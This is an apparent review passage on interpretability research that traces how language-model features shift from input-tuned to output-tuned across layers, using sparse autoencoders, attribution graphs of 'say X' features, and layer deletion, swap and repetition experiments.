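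*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain latents in words and grades each explanation with an input score and an output score. These scores rate how well the explanation captures the latent's trigger and its effects, so they are not comparable with those of Arad and colleagues. In Gemma-2-9B, both scores fell at intermediate depths, which suggests that middle latents are hard to describe even without a fixed list of tokens. Towards the end of the network, the input score recovered to above 80%, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth. The training is guided by activations, which may teach the model to describe triggers better than effects. This could explain why the output score was low in late layers even though late latents have been found to have the clearest effects on the output.

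Low scores in the middle layers therefore seem to have both causes. Some latents there have functions that no list of tokens describes, such as directing attention or supporting the copying of repeated text. Others affect tokens in ways that the logit lens shows incorrectly or that a single unrelated prompt doesn't reveal. The existing scores don't show how many latents belong to each group. Researchers could find out by replacing the logit-lens list with one based on measured effects, or with one from a lens that corrects for differences between layers.

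### Do latents change type or give way to others?

The profile compares separate samples of latents from each layer, so it doesn't show whether a late output latent continues an early input latent or is new. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so no latent persists from one layer to the next. Researchers can only look for corresponding latents in neighbouring layers.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. For each latent in a layer's output, they find the most similar latent in each of the previous layer's output, the MLP output and the attention output. They then check which of these matches are active at the same token. The latent was probably inherited if only the match from the previous layer is active, and probably introduced by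 the MLP if only the match from the MLP is active.

In Gemma-2-2B, the origin of many latents in layers 0 to 5 is unclear, and often no predecessor is active. The proportions of latents from each origin are fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, the share of inherited latents grows. The share that comes from the MLP alone has a small peak at layer 18 and then declines, so the last layers seem to create relatively few new latents.

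In the same model, output scores start to rise at about layer 17. This suggests that MLPs introduce many of the output latents around that depth and that the last layers mostly carry them forward. The evidence so far is only a coincidence in depth, because Laptev and colleagues did not compute the two scores for the latents they matched.

Other work also finds much continuity. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues report in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many latents pass through from the previous layer. Some are close to logical combinations of earlier latents, such as a latent that is active only when two others are, and some become more specialised in later layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches the latents of two layers one to one and finds that the matching depends on the autoencoders' sparsity. Matching all the latents accurately becomes harder once more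 than about 100 are active at a time.

Latents in neighbouring layers can match closely all along a chain even when the first and last latents have little in common. Suppose each latent has a similarity of 0.9 to the next. If the small differences are unrelated to each other, the similarity after ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Laptev and colleagues build their long chains from short steps because meanings change too much over many layers for direct matching.

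Similar decoder vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together in fixed proportion. Their proof concerns autoencoders trained at the same place in a model. Laptev and colleagues checked their own matches against activations and found that highly similar latents were usually active together. They also removed predecessors from the running model at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match switched off the later latent more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so the matches reflect some causal dependence.

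Suvorikova and colleagues also derive a formula that suggests how a latent might change type while its direction stays the same. Suppose a matrix $J$ converts small changes in the stream into changes in the logits. If $J$ is the same for every input, the similarity between the effects of two latents with decoder vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ is approximately

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho\,\cos(J d_1,\; J d_2)$$

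where $\rho$ measures how far the two latents are active together. Between layers, $J$ changes too, because fewer blocks remain above. The same direction could thus have little effect on the logits of its listed tokens at layer 12 and a strong one at layer 22. A latent in the later layer would then have a high output score and its counterpart in the earlier layer a low one, even with identical lists.

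This could account for a change in the output score, but a change in the input score is harder to explain. A latent that writes "primary" and is active on "primary" has a high input score. An output-tuned latent with the same list should be active one position earlier, before the word appears. In a model like Gemma, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, one direction can mean "the current token is *primary*" in an early layer and "the next token is *primary*" in a late one. An early latent and a late latent could therefore look alike even if neither developed from the other.

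A similar effect may explain a finding in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), which applied autoencoders from layers 0 and 2 of Pythia-12B to the residual stream throughout the model. The latents were highly active at first, much less active in the intermediate layers, and partly active again near the end, especially at the final output. The paper concludes that the model's early lexical and semantic features return when they are needed for its prediction. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a shared token direction is not an obvious explanation.

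A simpler possibility is that the autoencoders are unreliable away from the layer they were trained on. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an autoencoder from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small failed to account for 14% of the variance in its own layer. Applied to other layers without any change, it did much worse:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 47% |
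| 7 | 30% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 138% |

When the dictionary was applied two layers too late, its reconstruction was worse than guessing the average vector. One latent that was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 was active on 84–99% of them at layer 10, regardless of their position in the text. Anyone who looked only at its activity would conclude that the feature had become far more important.

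The autoencoders in *The Birth of Knowledge* had to span more than 30 layers. Until someone checks that the returning latents activate on the same words and have a matching effect on the output, their return is weak evidence that early latents come back in a new role.

The better-supported view is that most residual-stream latents resemble one in the layer before, with new ones entering from the MLPs until about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-2B. The shift from input-tuned to output-tuned could therefore involve both new latents replacing old ones and existing latents changing gradually. Computing input and output scores for latents matched from layer to layer would show how much each process contributes, and whether the low-scoring latents in the middle layers are in transition or form a separate group.

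## "Say X" features in traced circuits

Input and output scores describe latents one at a time, so they don't show how a latent that recognises one word leads to a latent that promotes another. Circuit tracing tries to show this for a single prompt by working out which latents the model uses and how much each contributes to the others. In many of the resulting diagrams, the last step before the output is a "say X" feature, a latent that is active when the model is about to produce X and promotes X. It is the counterpart of a prediction neuron.

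Much of the evidence comes from two papers Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tries it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

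The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed output of that layer's MLP, then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

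JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active at a time.

The reconstruction is far from perfect. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The repaired model gives exactly the original output, and the input to each latent is now a plain sum. Latent $s$ contributes

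$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

to latent $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through the fixed attention heads. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.

Suppose a "say Austin" latent has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.5 from a latent for Texas and 0.8 from a latent for naming capitals. The sum is 2.3, so the "say Austin" latent is active. It would be inactive if either input were missing.

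The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program removes those with little influence on the output, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes. The pruned graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then manually group latents with similar roles. Because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original, they test it by changing the latents' activations in the original model.

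### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. The graph has three main steps:

1. Latents for "Dallas", with some help from latents for "state", activate a group of latents for Texas.
2. Latents for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group.
3. The Texas and "say a capital" groups raise the score of "Austin", both directly and by activating a "say Austin" group.

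There is also a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

The researchers labelled the "capital" group based on the text that activates it. Four of its latents are most active on the exact word "capital", and another on phrases that mean "capital" in several languages. For the "say Austin" group, the researchers relied more on the tokens its latents promote. One of these latents is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin".

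Identifying the "say a capital" group required looking at both the tokens its latents promote and the contexts where they activate. One latent promotes the capitals of various US states. Another's top tokens seem unrelated to capitals, but it often activates right before the name of a country's capital. The output score would probably miss the second latent.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of latents at a time, setting its activations to −2 times their original values. Inhibiting the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas latents largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then named the capitals of other states, with probabilities of about a third each for Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something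 other than a capital.

The circuit therefore represents the concept "capital" and the tendency to name a capital in separate steps. The "capital" latents represent a word in the prompt, while the "say a capital" latents represent the kind of word that should come next, without specifying which capital.

Some of these effects on other latents were guaranteed in advance, because the intervention holds the model's activity in place up to a chosen layer, and any latent before that layer has to respond as the graph predicts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

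The clearest such change came from replacing the Texas latents with latents from similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | Top output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
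| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The places that are not US states needed four times the strength, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

The Texas latents are hard to place on a scale from input to output because the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They are well described as responding to text about Texas, so they count as input-tuned, but here the model activates them by inference. One of them is most active on text about law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to this prompt.

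### A word planned a line ahead

In the Dallas example, the latents closest to the output concern the next token. A rhyming couplet shows that latents can also concern a word several tokens away. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break between the two lines, where latents for words that rhyme with "it" activate latents for "rabbit" and "habit". These feed "say rabbit" latents at the last position, after "starving", and those promote "rabbit".

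Lindsey and colleagues changed the latents at the line break to test how this affected the last word of the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents raised the probability of "habit" after "His hunger was like a starving" from 19% to 95%. With the same suppression, but only "His hunger was" already written, the model continued with "a powerful habit". In a third test, they suppressed the latents for both words, injected a "green" latent from another poem and let the model write the whole line. It ended with "green" 73% of the time. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

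The "rabbit" latents at the line break therefore mainly influence output after the next token, "His". They also look like ordinary input-tuned latents. The "green" latent, for example, is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including when it is misspelled. The same latent can represent a word the model has just read or one for later use, so whether it is input-tuned or output-tuned doesn't determine what it does in a particular prompt.

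*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a simpler case in Qwen-3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. In the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" activate latents that promote "a" or "an". Some of the "accountant" latents also promote "accountant" or its beginning, even though the article has to come first.

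Setting latents like the "accountant" ones to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" in cases it had originally gotten right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong. Holding the other latents fixed made these effects much weaker, so the "accountant" latents affect the choice of article largely through the "say a/an" latents. A list of the tokens they promote would correctly include "accountant" but wouldn't show their effect on the article at this position.

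Couplets gave weaker results in Qwen-3. The larger models store information about the rhyme at the end of the first line and retrieve it near the end of the second. Changing the rhyme latents made the model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. In a small minority of couplets, a "say X" feature was active before the model reached X, such as a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

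*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four still smaller open models. Jacopin searched for latents whose output vectors point towards rhyming words and amplified them at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not reliably change. Steering clearly changed the rhyme in only two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and only when applied at the last token before the rhyming word.

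Because Jacopin chose the latents for the words they promote, this search could easily miss latents like the "rabbit" ones in Haiku. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the whole residual stream at the line break with that of a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, not a significant difference. So the line break probably doesn't carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed well enough for this test.

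### Early and late latents across many graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that the paths in most of their graphs begin with latents for tokens or other simple properties of the input. The paths end with latents that are "best understood in terms of the output tokens that they promote or suppress". More abstract latents are usually in between.

This supports the shift from input-tuned to output-tuned latents, but it doesn't show at which layers the shift happens. In the Haiku graphs, a latent's height shows the length of the longest path to it from the input, not its layer. An edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one, so a Texas latent must read from an earlier layer than any "say Austin" latent it activates, but the graphs don't show whether the two are one layer apart or twenty.

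Ameisen and colleagues give layer numbers for a circuit that completes an acronym in their 18-layer model. The prompt introduces the "National Digital Analytics Group" and opens a bracket with "N", and the model adds "DAG". Latents for "Analytics" contribute mostly through three groups: one promotes "A" as the second letter of the completion, one promotes completions that begin with "DA", and one promotes "DAG" itself. All three are in layer 13 or later, roughly the last quarter of the model. They also say that latents for specific input tokens are common in early layers and latents for specific output tokens are common in late ones, but they give no counts.

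Some late-layer latents activate just before a word but lower its score. Lindsey and colleagues found one that lowers the score of "Austin" and another that lowers the score of "rabbit" while raising those of "ra" and "bit". They suspect that these latents regulate the model's confidence, as others have suggested for suppression neurons, and note that they are prominent only in late layers.

The Haiku paper's most systematic evidence on depth comes from comparing translations. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 latents were active on the English text and 100 on the French, with 50 in common, the overlap would be 50/150, or 33%. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs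 as a baseline.

The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. This is consistent with the model turning words into concepts and then back into words. But as with the language neurons, activations alone don't show which latents recognise French and which promote it.

Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Latents in the first few layers track the language of the prompt, and replacing them with those for another language changed the language of the answer. Latents for the concept of an antonym are in the middle layers. Replacing them with synonym latents from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in all three languages.

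Closer to the output, the model has "say large" latents that work across languages, followed by language-specific ones. So the late latents in these examples help turn a shared concept into a French or Chinese word. The shared latents are also output-tuned, but towards a meaning that has different tokens in each language.

### Layer numbers from open models

Few studies of open models report the layers of "say X" latents, and the most direct figure is weak evidence. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, used automatic rules to sort latents from five graphs of Gemma-2-2B. The average layer was 16.4 for "say X" latents and 6.3 for latents that kept their role when the entity in the prompt changed, such as from Dallas to Oakland.

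However, a latent could count as "say X" only if it was in layer 7 or later. The model's layers run from 0 to 25, so latents spread evenly over the permitted layers would have an average layer of 16, almost exactly the reported figure. The rule also selects latents that are most active on words such as "is" and "the", without checking that they promote X.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how the 12-layer GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The latents that favour later years are often in the later layers, and the one that contributes most to "18" is in layer 8. In ordinary text, this latent is active on larger years in passages full of dates. It promotes numbers above about 12, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. "Promotes large numbers"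 describes its direct effect more accurately than "finds a later year", the label its activating text might suggest.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) looks at transcoder latents that are reliably active on specific tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, they are common in early layers, rare at layer 12 and more common again at layer 21. The late ones often link a word to the word that usually follows it, such as "apologize" to "for" or "will" to "be". They have a clear trigger and a clear effect, like the "contact" latent that promotes "lenses". The paper finds a similar dip in the middle of Llama but not in GPT-2.

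### What counts as a latent's layer

A cross-layer latent's layer number shows only where it reads. A latent that reads at layer 8 may write mostly at layer 11, so Goodfire had to add up what each latent writes to all later layers before estimating its effect on the logits.

A cross-layer transcoder can make a signal appear in an earlier layer than it would with ordinary transcoders, which have separate latents for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to latents in layer 1.

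*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents the cross-layer graph as better at separating new latents from those that the model merely carries forward. But this graph can also hide real steps. In the ordinary graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves out this interaction.

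This bias is partly reassuring for the depth profile. If cross-layer transcoders tend to assign a signal to the first layer where it appears, they should make "say X" latents look earlier than they are, yet the "say DAG" latents appear only in the last layers. Researchers can also look for "say X" latents without this complication in Neuronpedia's public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, which uses ordinary transcoders.

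The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Prompts with a clear one-word answer may also be the most likely to have a distinct "say X" feature at the end of the circuit.

The labels could also exaggerate the pattern. People assigned them by hand, partly from lists of the tokens each feature promotes, and these lists are usually more meaningful in late layers. An early feature that helps produce "Austin" through several later steps would probably not be labeled "say Austin".

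Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graphs also leave out any influence a latent has by changing where attention heads attend. In the antonym example, a crucial step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work this way, and the researchers had to add it to their diagram as a dotted line. The graphs therefore probably understate the role of middle latents that direct attention.

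## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Circuit tracing relies on prompts researchers choose and labels they write by hand. Researchers can avoid both by changing a whole layer, running the model on ordinary text and measuring how much its predictions change. This shows which layers affect the output most when changed, but it treats all the units in a layer as one block.

Lad and colleagues tested deleting and swapping layers in the paper where they also counted prediction and suppression neurons in 16 models. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. To delete a layer, they set the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks to zero. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the later one first. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact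 model, measuring how often the top token stayed the same and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

### Which layers a model can do without

Deleting or swapping layers left the models with 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but hardly affected GPT-2. In the layers between, the models tolerated both changes, and swaps did less harm than deletions.

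Swaps and deletions test different things. Suppose that one layer adds $f$ to the residual stream $x$ and the next adds $g$. The normal and swapped results are

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

If two layers add $f$ and $g$ to the residual stream $x$, and neither addition changes much about what the other layer computes, then either order gives roughly $x + f(x) + g(x)$, so swapping the layers is harmless even if both are essential. If deleting the first layer is harmless, the model works without $f(x)$, either because the addition was small, because other layers duplicated it, or because later layers made up for the loss.

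Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights over another's. In GPT-2 Medium, copying between neighbouring layers changed the output very little for 22 of the 23 pairs, but for the first two layers the KL divergence was 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests differed on which layers were safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the copy test. So even if swapping a model's layers changes its output very little, that doesn't show that the layers all do the same job.

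Lad and colleagues explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding. They describe it as a function of the current token only, but this is strictly true only of the first MLP in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after attention, and Gibson found that hundreds of its neurons respond to the surrounding text. In both models, every later layer depends on the first layer's output.

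### Joining word pieces and building features

Based on these results and earlier research, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages:

1. **Detokenization** joins nearby tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering** builds up more abstract features from them.
3. **Prediction ensembling** turns the features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening** removes whatever would add noise to the final prediction.

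In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Lad and colleagues call the account a hypothesis, while in another version they call it a "framework". They also use a different name for the last stage in the NeurIPS abstract, "residual calibration", which matters for the evidence below.

One sign of detokenization is that attention in early layers goes mostly to the last few tokens and becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues also looked for heads that join the pieces of a word, using 16-token inputs that ended in a four-token word such as "circumnavigate". In one layer 2 head of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of the word attended most strongly to the first, which did not happen with random tokens. Csordás and colleagues object that the decline in local attention is hard to interpret, because later heads might attend further back or to a broader set of tokens.

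Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide stronger evidence by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "poor", into two pieces, such as "po" and "or". They counted a word as rebuilt if the model's vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, resembled the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

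The researchers then copied the output of one block at a time from a successful run into a failed one, always at the second piece. For pairs that share the second piece, like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) moved the result 53% of the way to the other word. For pairs that share the first piece, like "folder" and "food", copying that layer's attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, but copying its MLP output moved it 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the current piece.

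In ordinary two-word phrases, which need no such joining, copying the attention output had about an eighth of the effect. Across twelve models, the joining took place within the first 6–30% of the layers. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual choice today, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. This explains why an early latent can respond to a whole word even when the tokenizer has split it. All the test words were English words that the model also has as single tokens, so rarer words might take longer.

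The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Around that peak, the logit lens still gave high-entropy predictions, spread over many tokens. Information about word sense is therefore present before the model has a confident prediction, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

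Lad and colleagues also write that the KL divergence between these early predictions and the final one is low. This is almost certainly a slip, because in discussing their own plot of the divergence they describe it as falling from the middle layers onwards. It also can't be right mathematically if the early predictions are close to uniform. The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from a uniform distribution over $V$ tokens is

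$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log V - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a final prediction with an entropy of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), this is about 7.8 nats. The early divergence must be high.

### From candidates to a final prediction

The logit-lens entropy falls steadily from about the middle of the model, where prediction neurons start to appear. Lad and colleagues take their "-ing" experiment as evidence that prediction and suppression neurons work as an ensemble. An ensemble would explain why the model tolerates losing a layer at these depths, since the remaining neurons would still mostly push the output in the same direction. But the model would tolerate the loss equally well if the layer did little.

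In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared the output of each swapped MLP block with its own usual output and with the usual output of the block it replaced. In the middle layers, a block that ran one place early produced output closer to the usual output of the block it replaced. The output of later blocks stayed close to their own usual output, which had little in common with that of their neighbours. This suggests that late MLPs are more specialised, as they would be if each one promoted its own set of tokens.

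To study the last stage, Lad and colleagues repeated layers instead of removing them, running each of five consecutive layers twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its final predictions, and repeating layers at 80–90% of its depth also improved benchmark scores. Lad and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which suppression neurons remove improbable tokens.

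However, repetition can lower the entropy without any suppression. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, so the leading one has a probability of 88%. If a repeated layer adds 1 to the leading token's logit, its probability rises to 95%. The drop in entropy also appears throughout the second half of the model, so the experiment doesn't separate sharpening from the ensembling that supposedly comes before it.

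Other evidence suggests that the last layers often make a prediction less certain. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short family stories that ended in a line such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". From about two thirds of the way through each model, the logit lens gave a high probability to words for relatives. In almost all the models, this probability dipped in the final layers, and the entropy, which had fallen earlier, rose.

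Phi-4-Reasoning was the most extreme case. On the hardest stories, the correct word ranked first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the end, where the top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained on. Still, a late rise in entropy fits "calibration" better than "sharpening", and is consistent with the idea that suppression and entropy neurons curb overconfident predictions.

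### One running guess

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, a rival to the four-stage account, every layer moves a single next-token prediction a little closer to its final form. If so, units at all depths should have some readable effect on the prediction, and late units would differ from early ones mainly because they act on a prediction that is already better.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* supports a version of this view called "guess-then-refine". It relies on the tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers by learning a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

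$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Training adjusts the lens so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The researchers applied the lens to Wikipedia text in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60–80% of the early predictions.

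It's not clear whether these early guesses come from the model or from the tuned lens. A tuned lens that could read nothing useful from the stream would still learn to output common tokens, because its offset alone can encode their frequency. The plain logit lens, which isn't trained, showed mostly rare tokens at the same depths. The researchers also trained lenses with the most common token's influence on training reduced to a thousandth of its usual level, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple frequency bias in the lens a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model uses the guesses.

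One of the paper's own experiments looks more like a switch between stages than gradual refinement. The researchers took Pythia-6.9B's internal vector from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

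*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also supports the idea of a running guess. It compares how internal vectors change from layer to layer with what different theories predict, and concludes that most layers behave like members of an ensemble rather than like successive steps of one calculation.

### What happens halfway through

Csordás and colleagues combine the two views. They found that Llama 3.1 70B does one kind of processing in its first half and another in its second. The size of each layer's contribution, relative to that of the residual stream, is fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle and grows again only in the last few layers. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half write against the stream's current content, while those in the second half reinforce it.

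Skipping a layer in the first half changes what many later layers compute. Skipping one in the second half affects later layers much less, although it matters just as much for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half integrates information, with layers possibly building on one another, while the second half makes largely independent improvements to the prediction. If so, the idea that layers refine a running guess would apply only to the second half.

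*Do Llamas Work in English?* reports a similar change in the middle, followed by another close to the end. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models simple tasks with a one-token answer, such as translating the French word "fleur" (flower) into Chinese. They followed the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent from layer to layer with the logit lens. They also measured the "token energy" of the internal vector $h$, which shows how strongly it aligns with the unembedding vectors $u_t$ of the tokens, relative to how strongly those vectors align with one another:

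$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, it went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, nearly uniform | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rising to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues describe these phases as working in input space, concept space and output space. In their view, the middle layers hold a concept that lies closer to its English word because most of the training text was English. They don't think the model translates everything into English first. The order of the phases agrees with the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "say large" latents that work in several languages come before language-specific ones.

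The low token energy in layers 41–70 means that most of the vector lies in directions that barely affect the token scores, even though the logit lens already shows a confident answer. A list of promoted tokens is therefore little help in interpreting units that write in those directions.

The three accounts largely describe the same curve:

| Account | Around the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
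| Lad and colleagues | Entropy starts to fall, prediction neurons appear | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |
| Csordás and colleagues | Additions shrink and start to reinforce the stream | Additions grow again |
| Wendler and colleagues | Entropy drops sharply, English answer appears | Answer changes to the target language |

Wendler and colleagues found a sudden drop in entropy, while Lad and colleagues found a gradual one. The difference may come from the choice of text. The prompts in the translation task all call for the same kind of answer, while ordinary text mixes easy and hard tokens. In two 32-layer models in the tuned-lens study, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. If entropy drops suddenly for each token but at different depths, the average across tokens will fall gradually.

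A more serious conflict concerns how much the layers depend on one another. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring middle layers barely affects the model, while Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half strongly affect later ones. But Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of mixed text, whereas Csordás and colleagues used ten maths problems and recorded the largest effect at any position. Both results can be true if a given layer matters little for most tokens but a lot for a few.

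*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many "experts" and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the seven most heavily weighted experts from one layer at a time, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer they tested. At the worst 5% of positions, however, the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats in the last layer, compared with at most 0.7 nats in the other layers.

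### Reasoning models, agents and experts

Most of the layer experiments used ordinary models of modest size. To see whether reasoning training changes the picture, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They located the start of the refinement phase in three ways: where layers begin to reinforce the stream, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the top five tokens of the two begin to overlap by more than 30%. On grade-school maths problems, the relative depths were:

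| Model | Reinforcement begins | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Reasoning version | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Reasoning version | 67% | 88% | 92% |

Reasoning training made little difference to the apparent boundary, so these models probably improve by writing out more steps rather than by processing each token more deeply. The choice of measure had a much larger effect, moving the apparent boundary by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

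*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) divides a model into phases of mixing, compressing and refining, and places the boundaries where extremely large activations appear and later disappear. These boundaries need not match those based on other markers.

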